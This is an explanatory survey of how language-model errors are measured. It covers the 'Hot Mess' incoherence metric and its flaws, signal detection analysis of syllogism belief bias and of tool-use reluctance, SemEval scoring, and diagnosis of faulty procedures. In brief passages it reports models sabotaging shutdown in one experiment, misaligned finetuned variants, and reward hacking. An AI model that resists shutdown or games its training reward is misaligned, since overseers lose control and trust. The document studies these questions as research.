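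In a blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They add that a system could still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that its developers trained it for. They therefore want relatively more research on mistakes in the training goal, including reward hacking, where a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

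### Objections and replies

RobertM (2026) objected in the blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a model's bias can be large even when it is a small share of the model's total error. Suppose one model has a total error of 1.0 and an error-incoherence of 0.8, and another has a total error of 0.1 and an error-incoherence of 0. The first has a bias² of 0.2, twice the other's, even though bias makes up a much smaller share of its error. RobertM's own example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is close to 1, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that such a model won't coherently pursue harmful goals.

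One of the researchers replied that this would still be a much better position to be in, because an unintended goal would be less likely to stay the same across copies of the model or over time. The researcher also pointed out that the study concerns what failures look like when they happen, and that when developers make models more reliable, they reduce total error without specifically targeting bias or variance.

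That answers only part of the worry. The formulas compare the results of separate attempts and don't measure how consistently a model behaves within one. An agent that chose a different harmful goal each time, and pursued it competently to the end, could have high error-incoherence. In an earlier reply, the research team conceded that it had not studied consistency within a single attempt and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the conference website uses "incoherence" where the current version uses "error-incoherence". The researchers also revised the blog post, and one of them apologised for sloppy parts of it.

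RobertM also thought the claims about size were overstated, noting that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. The researcher replied that two of the study's three comparisons did show incoherence clearly rising with intelligence. One was the optimiser task. The other was a survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, people and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Neither tested a practical language model. The revised blog post describes the relationship as inconsistent, which fits the evidence better.

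Other readers questioned the finding on length. One called it obvious, since harder tasks produce more mistakes and therefore more variance. But harder tasks could also produce more of the same mistake, as questions built on popular misconceptions do, so the result could have gone the other way. Comparing responses to the same question also removes most differences in difficulty.

Another critic accepted the correlation but doubted that it revealed anything about the models. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can make a case for almost any of them. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers, whichever model wrote them. Some of the data fit this explanation. On GPQA, error-incoherence rose with length in nearly the same way for every size of Qwen3. But the OpenAI models differed from each other on SWE-bench,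 where o4-mini's incoherence started higher and o3-mini's rose more steeply, so the tasks can't account for everything. None of the experiments separates the effect of the tasks from that of the models. The correlation is still useful for predicting where a model's answers will be unstable, but it is weak evidence about how AI systems in general fail.

### Why accurate models score as incoherent

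*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found a more basic problem in the metric itself. The problem is worst in the logarithmic version when a model answers with a single letter, as the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models did in the comparisons by size.

Suppose a model picks the correct option in eight of nine attempts. After the adjustment, each attempt gives its chosen option a probability of almost 1 and the others about 10⁻¹². The geometric mean is (10⁻¹²)^(1/9), or about 0.05, for the correct option and (10⁻¹²)^(8/9), or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, for the wrong option chosen in the ninth attempt. After these are rescaled to add up to 1, the model's average answer gives the correct option practically all the probability. Its bias is therefore almost zero, and nearly all its error counts as variance.

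If g is the share of attempts that are correct and c is the share that give the commonest answer, then approximately

error-incoherence = (1 − c) / (1 − g).

When the most common answer is correct, c equals g and the result is 1, no matter how rarely the model errs. Graham and colleagues ran made-up sets of nine answers through the Hot Mess study's code. The table shows their results, with the squared-error version for comparison.

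| Correct answers | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Logarithmic | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.578 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.500 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine has higher error-incoherence than one that spreads its answers evenly over all three options. Squared error gives less extreme figures but the same ranking. If a model's accuracy on a question rises from 60% to 90%, with all its errors going to one wrong option, its squared error-incoherence also rises from 0.6 to 0.9, even though two of its answers to that question now agree 82% of the time instead of 52%. Hägele and colleagues report similar results with the logarithmic and squared versions, but both versions have this problem.

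The effect carries over to whole tests, where the logarithmic measure is roughly the number of attempts that depart from the model's commonest answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Imagine a small and a large model that each attempt 100 questions ten times:

- The small model always gives the same wrong answer to 20 questions and gets 20 others right seven times out of ten. It has 260 wrong attempts, of which 60 depart from its commonest answer, so its error-incoherence is 60/260, or 0.23.
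- The large model always gives the same wrong answer to only two questions and gets the 20 unstable ones right eight times out of ten. It has 60 wrong attempts, of which 40 depart from its commonest answer, so its error-incoherence is 40/60, or 0.67.

Both models get all the other questions right every time. The large model is more accurate and changes its answers less often, but its error-incoherence is almost three times as high.

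Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the three families:

- Entropy, the same measure of spread as in semantic entropy.
- Self-disagreement, how often two attempts at the same question differ.
- Flip rate, how often an attempt differs from the model's commonest answer.
- Lapse rate, how often the model gets wrong a question that it usually gets right.

On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. Error-incoherence, however, was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The four measures fell in the same way on GPQA.

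These results don't contradict each other, because a model's answers can become more stable while variance makes up a growing share of its remaining errors. Hägele and colleagues studied that share, and for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 it tended to rise with model size on the hardest questions. But that rise is no reason to expect larger models to behave more erratically. The finding on reasoning length holds up better. Models were less accurate on the science questions where they reasoned for longer. The flaw in the metric should have tended to lower their error-incoherence on those questions, but it rose. The flaw also can't easily explain the difference in error-incoherence between long and short attempts at the same question, because those attempts were about equally accurate.

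### Reasoning can make wrong answers more alike

It would be a mistake to conclude from the Hot Mess study that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers random. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks, with eight attempts at each problem. Qwen3 has a switch that turns its written reasoning on or off, so Althoubi could compare a model with itself. The measure was the probability that two wrong attempts at the same problem agree:

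C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1),

where n is the number of wrong attempts and nₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If four of five wrong attempts give 12 and the fifth gives 15, C is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4), or 0.6.

Turning reasoning on raised average C in all ten comparisons, with a median rise of 0.13. For the smaller model on GPQA, the average rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two settings had errors on different problems. When Althoubi kept only problems with at least two errors in both settings, C still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

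This is compatible with the finding on length, because Althoubi compared some reasoning with none, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter. The studies also used different measures. C describes how alike a model's wrong answers to a question are, while error-incoherence also depends on how often the model is right. Model A's wrong answers to a question always agree, so its C is 1, but its error-incoherence is 0.9.

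The evidence on model size also conflicts. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that only inconsistent errors became rarer with size. The share of errors that were fully consistent must therefore have grown. This resembles Hägele and colleagues' result on easy questions more than their result on hard ones.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) applies a similar split to probability judgments, which should obey the law of total probability. For example, the chance that a match goes ahead should equal the chance that it rains and the match goes ahead, plus the chance that it stays dry and the match goes ahead. The test measures how far a model's answers miss this equality under three wordings of the same question. Gaps of +6, −5 and −1 average zero and are treated as noise from the wording, while gaps of +6, +5 and +7 indicate a persistent contradiction.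 *Latent Coherence* uses "incoherence" for the persistent part, which is almost the opposite of its meaning in the Hot Mess study.

### Ambiguity and indifference

A model can also vary its answers without being confused or contradicting itself. Graham and colleagues identify two reasons. One is ambiguity, where a question has several reasonable readings and the model adopts different ones on different attempts. They cite an experiment in which models working through a series of problems had been told to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers later found that most of this resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

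The other reason is indifference. In another experiment, models had to choose which country's citizens to save even if they had no preference, so trivial associations with the countries' names could have determined their answers. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

A bias–variance split can't separate real inconsistency from other causes of variation. On one of the Hot Mess study's safety questions, about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between options A and B on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it had some of the highest variance in the dataset. The model may have no stable attitude to being disconnected, but it may also have read the question in different ways or had no preference between the two options.

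To reduce both problems, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that have either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Models answered in their own words, so they could say that a question was unclear or that they had no preference. A model that said so every time counted as consistent. Each model answered each question 20 times. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then grouped the answers so that no one person could sincerely hold answers from two different groups.

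The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average entropy of 0.06, equivalent to about 1.06 equally common positions per question. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. Versions of GPT-4.1 trained further on one narrow kind of data were less consistent, with average entropy 0.10 to 0.85 higher. Researchers use such versions to study misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend. A version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked "Who are you?" A count of its harmful answers wouldn't show whether it had one stable bad character or kept switching between several.

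The judge model seems reliable. When Graham and colleagues shuffled the answers and had it sort them again, it gave the same verdict 92% of the time on whether a set contained more than one position. The choice of questions is a greater weakness. The researchers chose questions they considered clear and important, which tend to be the ones developers train ordinary models to answer in a fixed way. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour those models and that a low score doesn't prove a model coherent. The results therefore support the comparison with the narrowly trained versions better than any general claim about how consistent ordinary models are.

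## Separating the ability to judge validity from a lean towards one answer

Repeated attempts show whether an error recurs, but not what causes it. On a task with only two answers, such as "valid" and "invalid", a model may err because it can't tell valid arguments from invalid ones, or because it favours one answer even though it can tell them apart fairly well. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people perceive uncertain signals, measures these two causes separately.

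### Hits and false alarms

The theory starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of valid arguments that a judge calls valid. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of invalid arguments that the judge also calls valid. If a test has equal numbers of both, accuracy is the average of H and 1 − FA, so two quite different judges can tie:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.75 | 0.90 |
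| False-alarm rate | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.35 | 1.53 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | −0.51 |

The last two rows come from a simple model. Each argument gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is valid, and the judge answers "valid" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence follows one bell curve for invalid arguments and another, centred higher, for valid ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A negative criterion means the judge leans towards "valid", and a positive one towards "invalid".

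Call the halfway point 0, so that the centres lie at −d′/2 and +d′/2. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Then z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the sensitivity, and adding them gives the criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

For Judge B, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53, and c is −½ (1.28 − 0.25) = −0.51. Judge B is slightly better than Judge A at telling the arguments apart, but is no more accurate because it labels arguments "valid" too readily. With a threshold at the halfway point, Judge B would be right about 78% of the time. The judges' equal accuracy also depends on the proportion of valid arguments. If 90% were valid, Judge A would still score 75%, but Judge B would score 87%.

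A judge who always answers "valid" has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite, so d′ is undefined. A common solution is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of valid arguments and the number of invalid ones. With 200 valid and 200 invalid arguments, both rates become 200.5/201, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of −2.81.

### Measuring the influence of belief

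Logic and belief agree on two of the four types of syllogism (valid believable and invalid unbelievable) and conflict on the other two. The simplest measure of the content effect is the gap in accuracy between items where they agree and items where they conflict. On a balanced test, a reasoner who goes only by believability has a gap of 100 percentage points.

A reasoner who always answers "valid" has a gap of zero, because half the items in each group are valid. A careful reasoner also has a gap of zero, but the two differ in sensitivity.

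Sensitivity and criterion can also mislead when calculated only for the whole test. The reasoner who goes by believability accepts half of the valid arguments and half of the invalid ones, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of 0, the same as tossing a coin. If the evaluator splits the test by believability, with 100 items of each type, this reasoner's c is −2.58 for believable conclusions and +2.58 for unbelievable ones.

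### Does belief change the reasoning?

Psychologists have long known that people accept believable conclusions more readily, but they disagree about why. On the older view, belief changes how people reason. They accept an argument with little scrutiny if they believe its conclusion, and look harder for flaws if they doubt it. The evidence came from subtracting the share of invalid arguments that people accepted from the share of valid arguments they accepted. The difference tended to be smaller for believable conclusions, which suggested that people reasoned less well about them.

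In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that belief bias is a response bias, meaning that belief moves only the threshold. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, summarise the objection to the older method, which is that changes in proportions are not comparable when they start from different baselines. Suppose someone accepts 75% of valid and 25% of invalid arguments when the conclusions are unbelievable, and 95% and 62% when they are believable. The difference between the two rates falls from 50 points to 33, but d′ is about 1.35 in both cases, so only the threshold has moved.

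This conclusion depends on whether the bell curves describe people's judgments well. Confidence ratings can test this, because each level of confidence acts as a different threshold. If subtraction were the right method, plotting hits against false alarms at each level would give a straight line, but the plots are curved, as signal detection theory predicts. Klauer and Kellen disputed the argument in a 2011 reply, partly because the way people use a rating scale can produce a curve by itself.

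### Fourteen models and an unbalanced test

Poddar and colleagues looked for the same bias in 14 language models. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each: one with nonsense words, one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. Twelve of the 14 models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed, and the average gap was 10.8 points.

They chose the gap over signal detection measures partly because the models gave only one-word verdicts, without confidence ratings. That is a weak reason, because the plot may be curved even if an evaluator lacks the ratings needed to see this.

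The mix of items is a bigger problem. The study's totals imply 18 valid believable, 58 valid unbelievable, 20 invalid believable and 64 invalid unbelievable syllogisms. Most of the conclusions are unbelievable because the researchers counted nonsense ones as unbelievable. A model that always answered "invalid" would get 64 of 82 items right where logic and belief agree and 20 of 78 where they conflict, a gap of 52 percentage points, even though belief had no influence on its answers. A model that always answered "valid" would have a gap of −52 points.

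A lean alone produces a gap of 0.52 times the difference between a model's accuracy on invalid items and its accuracy on valid ones. The table compares this predicted gap with the measured gap for five of the models. The values of d′ and c follow from the precision and recall that Poddar and colleagues report.

| Model | Accuracy | d′ | c | Measured gap | Gap from lean alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
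| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 1.1 | 1.5 | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 1.2 | 0.7 | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 72.7% | 2.6 | 1.5 | +28.0 | +30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9% | 2.5 | 0.1 | +12.5 | +2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 1.4 | −0.8 | −13.7 | −25 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B are a real example of the two judges, with similar accuracy and sensitivity but opposite leans. Belief seems to have pulled Gemma in the usual direction by about 11 points, even though its negative gap suggests that it does better when logic and belief conflict. Its lean towards "valid" alone would have produced an even more negative gap. Qwen3-Next Thinking's lean towards "invalid" completely explains its large measured gap.

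Over all 14 models, the lean accounts for about seven of the 10.8 points. The remainder, about four points, is positive for 12 of the models, so belief probably does influence most of them, but less than the full gap suggests. The effect is also small in most of the best models, as four of the six with accuracy above 95% had gaps below two points.

### Validity and plausibility inside the model

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, use a formula that avoids the problem with the mix of items. It gives each of the four types equal weight:

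content effect = ½ [(valid plausible − valid implausible) + (invalid implausible − invalid plausible)]

Each term is the accuracy on that type, as a fraction. The result runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for a model that always gives the same answer, whatever the mix of types. The researchers built 1,280 syllogisms from sets of related terms such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". They tested ten models and reported detailed results for two. Without written reasoning, the content effect was 0.348 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.213 for Qwen3-14B. With written reasoning, it fell to 0.096 and 0.014.

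The accuracy figures for direct answers are detailed enough to work out d′ and c for each kind of conclusion, using the half-response correction:

| Model and conclusions | Right on valid | Right on invalid | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, plausible | 100% | 67.5% | 2.93 | −1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, implausible | 60.9% | 98.0% | 2.25 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-14B, plausible | 97.3% | 90.8% | 3.15 | −0.26 |
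| Qwen3-14B, implausible | 60.9% | 97.1% | 2.10 | 0.78 |

Both models lean towards "valid" when the conclusion is plausible and towards "invalid" when it isn't. So a large part of the content effect is a shift in the threshold for answering "valid", as Dube, Rotello and Heit argued for people. Sensitivity also seems to be lower for implausible conclusions, the opposite of what the older view of human reasoning would predict. This finding is less certain because each row covers only about 200 arguments, and the figure of 2.93 depends heavily on the correction for the perfect score.

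Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the source of the effect in the models' activations. They took a model's average activations just before it answered "valid" and subtracted the average just before it answered "invalid", which gave them a direction that represents validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, by asking the models whether each conclusion on its own was true or false.

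The validity and plausibility directions were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). For two control concepts, including whether a request is harmful, the similarity with validity was only −0.17 to 0.13. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations at certain late layers could also reverse its judgments of validity, and adding the validity direction could reverse its judgments of truth.

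Models with more similar directions tended to have larger content effects, but similarity can't be the whole explanation, because written reasoning greatly reduced the effect without significantly changing the similarity. The experiment also doesn't show whether plausibility moves the threshold or gets mixed into the evidence, since either could reverse a verdict.

### Deciding whether to act

The same distinction applies to AI agents, which have to decide whether to use a tool before they decide how. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the When2Call benchmark. Google's gemma-2-9b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) when cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't were weighted equally. But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it most of the time, often when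 it shouldn't have.

A criterion from one benchmark isn't comparable with a criterion from another, because each is relative to that benchmark's mix of examples. Dong and colleagues therefore built a diagnostic called FlipAct, in which a rule calculates the strength of the evidence for every question. Each question describes the state of an object and a tool, and asks whether using the tool would be wise. If v is the object's distance from its normal state and t is the tool's effect, the evidence for acting is

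ΔU = |v| − |v + t|.

A humidifier (t = 2) brings a very dry room (v = −2) back to normal, so ΔU is 2 and the right answer is "yes". In a dangerously wet room (v = 3), ΔU is 3 − 5 = −2 and the right answer is "no". A model needs the same knowledge of humidifiers in both cases, and only the state of the room changes the answer.

Dong and colleagues then fit a curve to each model's answers:

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ))).

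The slope, a, measures sensitivity. The criterion, τ, is the amount of evidence at which the model answers "yes" half the time. Among 44 open models, the larger ones in each family were usually more sensitive. Qwen3's slope, for example, rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The criterion was clear enough to interpret for 21 models that answered without written reasoning, and 18 of them were too reluctant to act.

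Some of that reluctance was a preference for the word "no". The researchers also asked questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means the model should act. Of the 16 models tested this way, four mainly preferred the word, while the other 12 were still reluctant to act. An evaluator could test for a lean towards "invalid" in the same way, by sometimes asking whether the conclusion fails to follow.

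The criterion, τ, has weaknesses as a measure. Most of the models' answers depended on whether ΔU was negative, not on its size, so a gradual curve describes them poorly. Nine of the 21 models never reached 50% "yes" at any level of evidence, so their τ is an extrapolation. τ is also almost exactly proportional to c divided by d′, so it moves towards zero when a model becomes more sensitive, even if c stays the same. Sensitivity on FlipAct agreed with d′ on three of four other benchmarks, but τ did not consistently predict c on them, so a model's lean on one task is poor evidence of its lean on another.

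### Confidence in factual answers

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the theory to models' confidence in their own answers. Three small models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Here the two kinds of case are right and wrong answers, and the evidence is the average log-probability the model gave to the text of its answer.

Cacioli tested whether temperature works like a change of criterion and found that it moved the criterion but also changed sensitivity. Higher temperatures made confidence a better guide to which answers were right. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AUROC rose from 0.738 at the lowest temperature to 0.809 at the highest. Accuracy, however, fell in every condition, and for the base version of the model it dropped from 59.2% to 33.6%. Comparisons of sensitivity between models therefore need to use the same temperature.

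The study also found that the bell curves had unequal widths, whereas the formulas for d′ and c assume equal ones. If the widths differ, moving the threshold changes d′ even when the judge's ability stays the same. Cacioli used a version of d′ that allows for this, and concluded that Mistral-7B separated right from wrong answers better than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by 1.97 to 1.39. But Llama scored higher on AUROC, which doesn't assume bell curves, by 0.773 to 0.713. Grouping the confidence values differently lowered Mistral's figures to about 1.5. The ranking depends on the method, so this comparison doesn't establish which model is more sensitive.

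### The SemEval score

Some evaluators combine accuracy and the content effect in one number. SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, did so in 2026 for Task 11, which asked participants to build systems that judge syllogisms regardless of plausibility. The score is

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

The organisers' website describes the score only as a ratio of accuracy to content effect, without a logarithm or units, but participants' papers give the full formula. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 95.29, a content effect of 3.21 and a score of 39.08. The content effect must be in percentage points, because 95.29 / (1 + ln(1 + 3.21)) is 39.1, whereas entering it as the fraction 0.0321 would give 92.4.

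SemEval's content effect is the average of two parts, each of which ignores the direction of the difference:

- The cross-plausibility part compares accuracy on plausible and implausible arguments that are equally valid or invalid.
- The intra-plausibility part compares accuracy on valid and invalid arguments that are equally plausible or implausible.

The intra-plausibility effect measures a lean towards one answer, which has nothing to do with content. A system that always answers "valid" has a cross-plausibility effect of 0 and an intra-plausibility effect of 100, so its total "content effect", the average of the two, is 50.

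*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) describes one version of a system in which a language model translated each argument into logical notation and Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, decided whether it was valid. Translation errors usually made valid arguments invalid but seldom made invalid ones valid, so the system was right on about 98% of invalid arguments and 52% of valid ones. Its content effect was 26.28, even though plausibility made little difference to its accuracy. Averaged over all the test rounds, accuracy differed by 3.4 points between plausible and implausible valid arguments, and by 0.8 points between plausible and implausible invalid ones.

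Small content effects also lower the score sharply. At a fixed accuracy of 95%, the score is 95 with a content effect of 0, 56 with an effect of 1 and 45 with an effect of 2. Raising the effect from 10 to 20 lowers the score only from 28 to 23.5. The table shows how this affects a test with 48 arguments of each type.

| Errors | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 100 |
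| One | 99.48% | 1.04 | 58.1 |
| Two, both on the same type | 98.96% | 2.08 | 46.5 |
| Four, one on each type | 97.92% | 0 | 97.9 |

A single error lowers the score by 42 points, and three more errors on the right items restore nearly all of them. The second row matches a result in Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, where two versions of a system had an accuracy of 99.48%, an effect of 1.04 and a score of 58.05. Other versions made no errors on the same test and scored 100.

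Kartáč and colleagues argue that the score mostly amplifies chance. Suppose a system is equally accurate on all four types, with a probability a of getting any item right. Its measured accuracies will still differ a little from type to type. Because the content effect ignores the direction of each difference, these accidents add up instead of cancelling out. With N items of each type, the expected effect is about

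200 √(a(1 − a) / (πN)).

For a 98% accurate system tested on 48 items of each type, this comes to 2.3 points, enough to reduce its score to about 45. When Kartáč and colleagues compared the English-language submissions with simulated unbiased systems, only four had a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce.

Their formula also changes how other results should be interpreted. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) report in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* that Gemini 3 Flash, asked directly, had an accuracy of 98.43%, a content effect of 2.13 and a score of 45.74. They attribute two of its errors to plausibility. But an unbiased system with that accuracy would have an expected content effect of about 2.0, so the measured effect is not evidence of bias.

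Mistakes in the answer key can lower measured accuracy as much as mistakes by the system. Kartáč and colleagues traced six of their system's ten test errors to disagreements between ancient and modern logic. The two disagree, for example, about whether "it is not true that any flower is a plant" means that no flowers are plants or only that some aren't.

Keeping the direction of each difference, as Bertolazzi and colleagues do, would solve part of the problem, because chance would then raise the measured effect as often as it lowered it. But a small test would still be imprecise. With 48 arguments of each type and 98% accuracy, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take roughly 3,000 arguments.

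## Classifying wrong answers by the rule that produces them

Favouring the answer "valid" is one of the simplest faulty rules a reasoner can follow. On a question with only two possible answers, all wrong answers are the same, but when more answers are possible, the particular wrong answer a reasoner gives can help identify the rule behind it. In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton used this idea in BUGGY, a computer system for diagnosing the faulty procedures pupils use in subtraction. They called these procedures bugs, after the errors in computer programs.

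### Faulty subtraction rules

One bug is to subtract the smaller digit in each column from the larger, whichever is on top. For 671 − 28, a pupil with this bug works out 8 − 1 = 7 and 7 − 2 = 5, copies the 6, and writes 657. The right answer is 643. Because 1 is smaller than 8, the pupil should have borrowed from the tens column. The bug gives the right answer when no column needs borrowing. On a test where 80% of the items need no borrowing, this pupil scores 80%, the same as a pupil who can borrow but makes a careless mistake on one item in five.

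The table shows the answers that the correct procedure and three bugs give to three problems.

| Procedure | 586 − 243 | 671 − 28 | 305 − 109 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 343 | 643 | 196 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 343 | 657 | 204 |
| Borrows ten but never reduces the next column | 343 | 653 | 206 |
| Borrows ten but doesn't reduce the next column if it has a zero on top | 343 | 643 | 206 |

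The first problem can't distinguish any of them. Marking the second only as right or wrong would hide the difference between the answers 657 and 653.

In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) say that a pupil has a bug only if the bug predicts which problems the pupil gets wrong, and the digits of each wrong answer, across the whole test. Random errors are unlikely to meet this standard. Multiple-choice questions provide much weaker evidence, because if a model's errors fall evenly on three wrong options, a third of them will match whichever option a theory predicts.

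### Pupils the programs could and couldn't diagnose

Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, summarises Brown and Burton's results for 1,325 pupils who took a 15-item subtraction test. More than 20% of the answer sheets matched one of the proposed bugs exactly, and another 20% came close. In 107 cases, the pupil had trouble borrowing from zero and had missed all six items that required it, but before the diagnosis was known only to have scored 60%.

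Many other pupils fitted no known bug. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed on about half of the children they analysed. Some errors are slips, such as writing 7 − 2 = 4, and pupils also change their procedures. *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples* (VanLehn, 1985) reports that bugs appear and disappear over short periods, often without any teaching in between and sometimes during a single test.

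Brown and VanLehn's repair theory offers an explanation for why pupils seem to switch bugs, or faulty procedures. Suppose a pupil who hasn't learned to borrow from zero tries 305 − 109. The pupil needs to reduce the zero in the tens column by one, can't, and improvises. Skipping the step gives 206. Taking the one from the hundreds column instead gives 106. If the pupil improvises differently each time, a bias–variance split would count much of the error as variance, even though the same gap in knowledge causes it.

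The theory also predicts which bugs should exist. Brown and VanLehn had a computer delete parts of the correct procedure and apply a fixed set of repairs wherever the remaining steps got stuck. This produced 33 procedures. One was correct, 21 were known bugs, ten were bugs nobody had observed, and one was so implausible that experts thought no pupil would follow it. But there were 89 known bugs, so the theory accounted for less than a quarter of them.

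### Wrong rules that give right answers

Finding the rule behind wrong answers can also cast doubt on right ones. Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues (1980), in *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*, studied a 64-item test on adding and subtracting positive and negative numbers. One pupil always added the two numbers as if neither had a sign, then attached the sign of the number with the larger absolute value. This rule gives a wrong answer for 12 + −3 (15) but the right one for −14 + −5 (−19). For subtractions, the pupil correctly converted them to additions, then made the same mistake. On a set of 16 items, the pupil got eight right.

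Tatsuoka and colleagues call such answers "false corrects". Removing them would have meant changing as many as 27 of the 64 marks from right to wrong. Whether to remove them depends on the purpose of the test, as it does with solution hacking.

A wrong rule can give the right answer when a question happens to use certain numbers. Tatsuoka (1987), in *Toward an Integration of Item-Response Theory and Cognitive Error Diagnosis*, describes a rule that 2.8% of pupils used when subtracting mixed numbers. When they had to borrow, they took one from the whole number and added 10 to the numerator, whatever the denominator was, which is correct only when the denominator is 10.

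- For 3 1/10 − 1 3/10, the rule turns 3 1/10 into 2 11/10 and gives 1 8/10, which is right, because one whole is ten tenths.
- For 3 1/5 − 1 3/5, it turns 3 1/5 into 2 11/5 and gives 1 8/5, or 2 3/5. The right answer is 1 3/5, because one whole is only five fifths.

These pupils would get full marks on a test in which every such item used tenths, so Tatsuoka recommends including at least one item with a different denominator.

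### Skills, slips and guesses

BUGGY's approach assumes that a pupil follows a definite procedure. *Observations about the application of artificial intelligence research to education* calls researchers who took this deterministic view "romantic and too optimistic", because psychologists had been using probabilistic models of behaviour for years. It does praise their emphasis on finding bugs.

Tatsuoka's method, called rule space, allows for some randomness. It plots each pupil's pattern of right and wrong answers on a map whose coordinates are the pupil's estimated ability and how unusual the pattern is for that ability. Each known faulty rule also has a point on the map, which marks the pattern it produces when applied perfectly. Pupils who follow the rule with a few slips land near that point, and a statistical procedure assigns each pupil to the most probable rule.

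Later cognitive diagnosis models estimate which skills a person has from a table of the skills each question needs. One of the simplest is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". Let η be 1 if the person has every skill that a question needs, and 0 if any is missing. The probability of a right answer is then

P(right) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η).

If η is 1, this equals 1 − s, where s is the probability of a slip. If η is 0, it equals g, the probability of getting the question right without the skills, usually called the guess parameter.

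Suppose s is 0.1 and g is 0.2 on four questions that require borrowing, and a pupil gets the first three right and the last one wrong. The probability of this pattern is 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 for a pupil who can borrow and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 for one who can't. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this pupil can borrow is 0.0729 / (0.0729 + 0.0064), or 92%.

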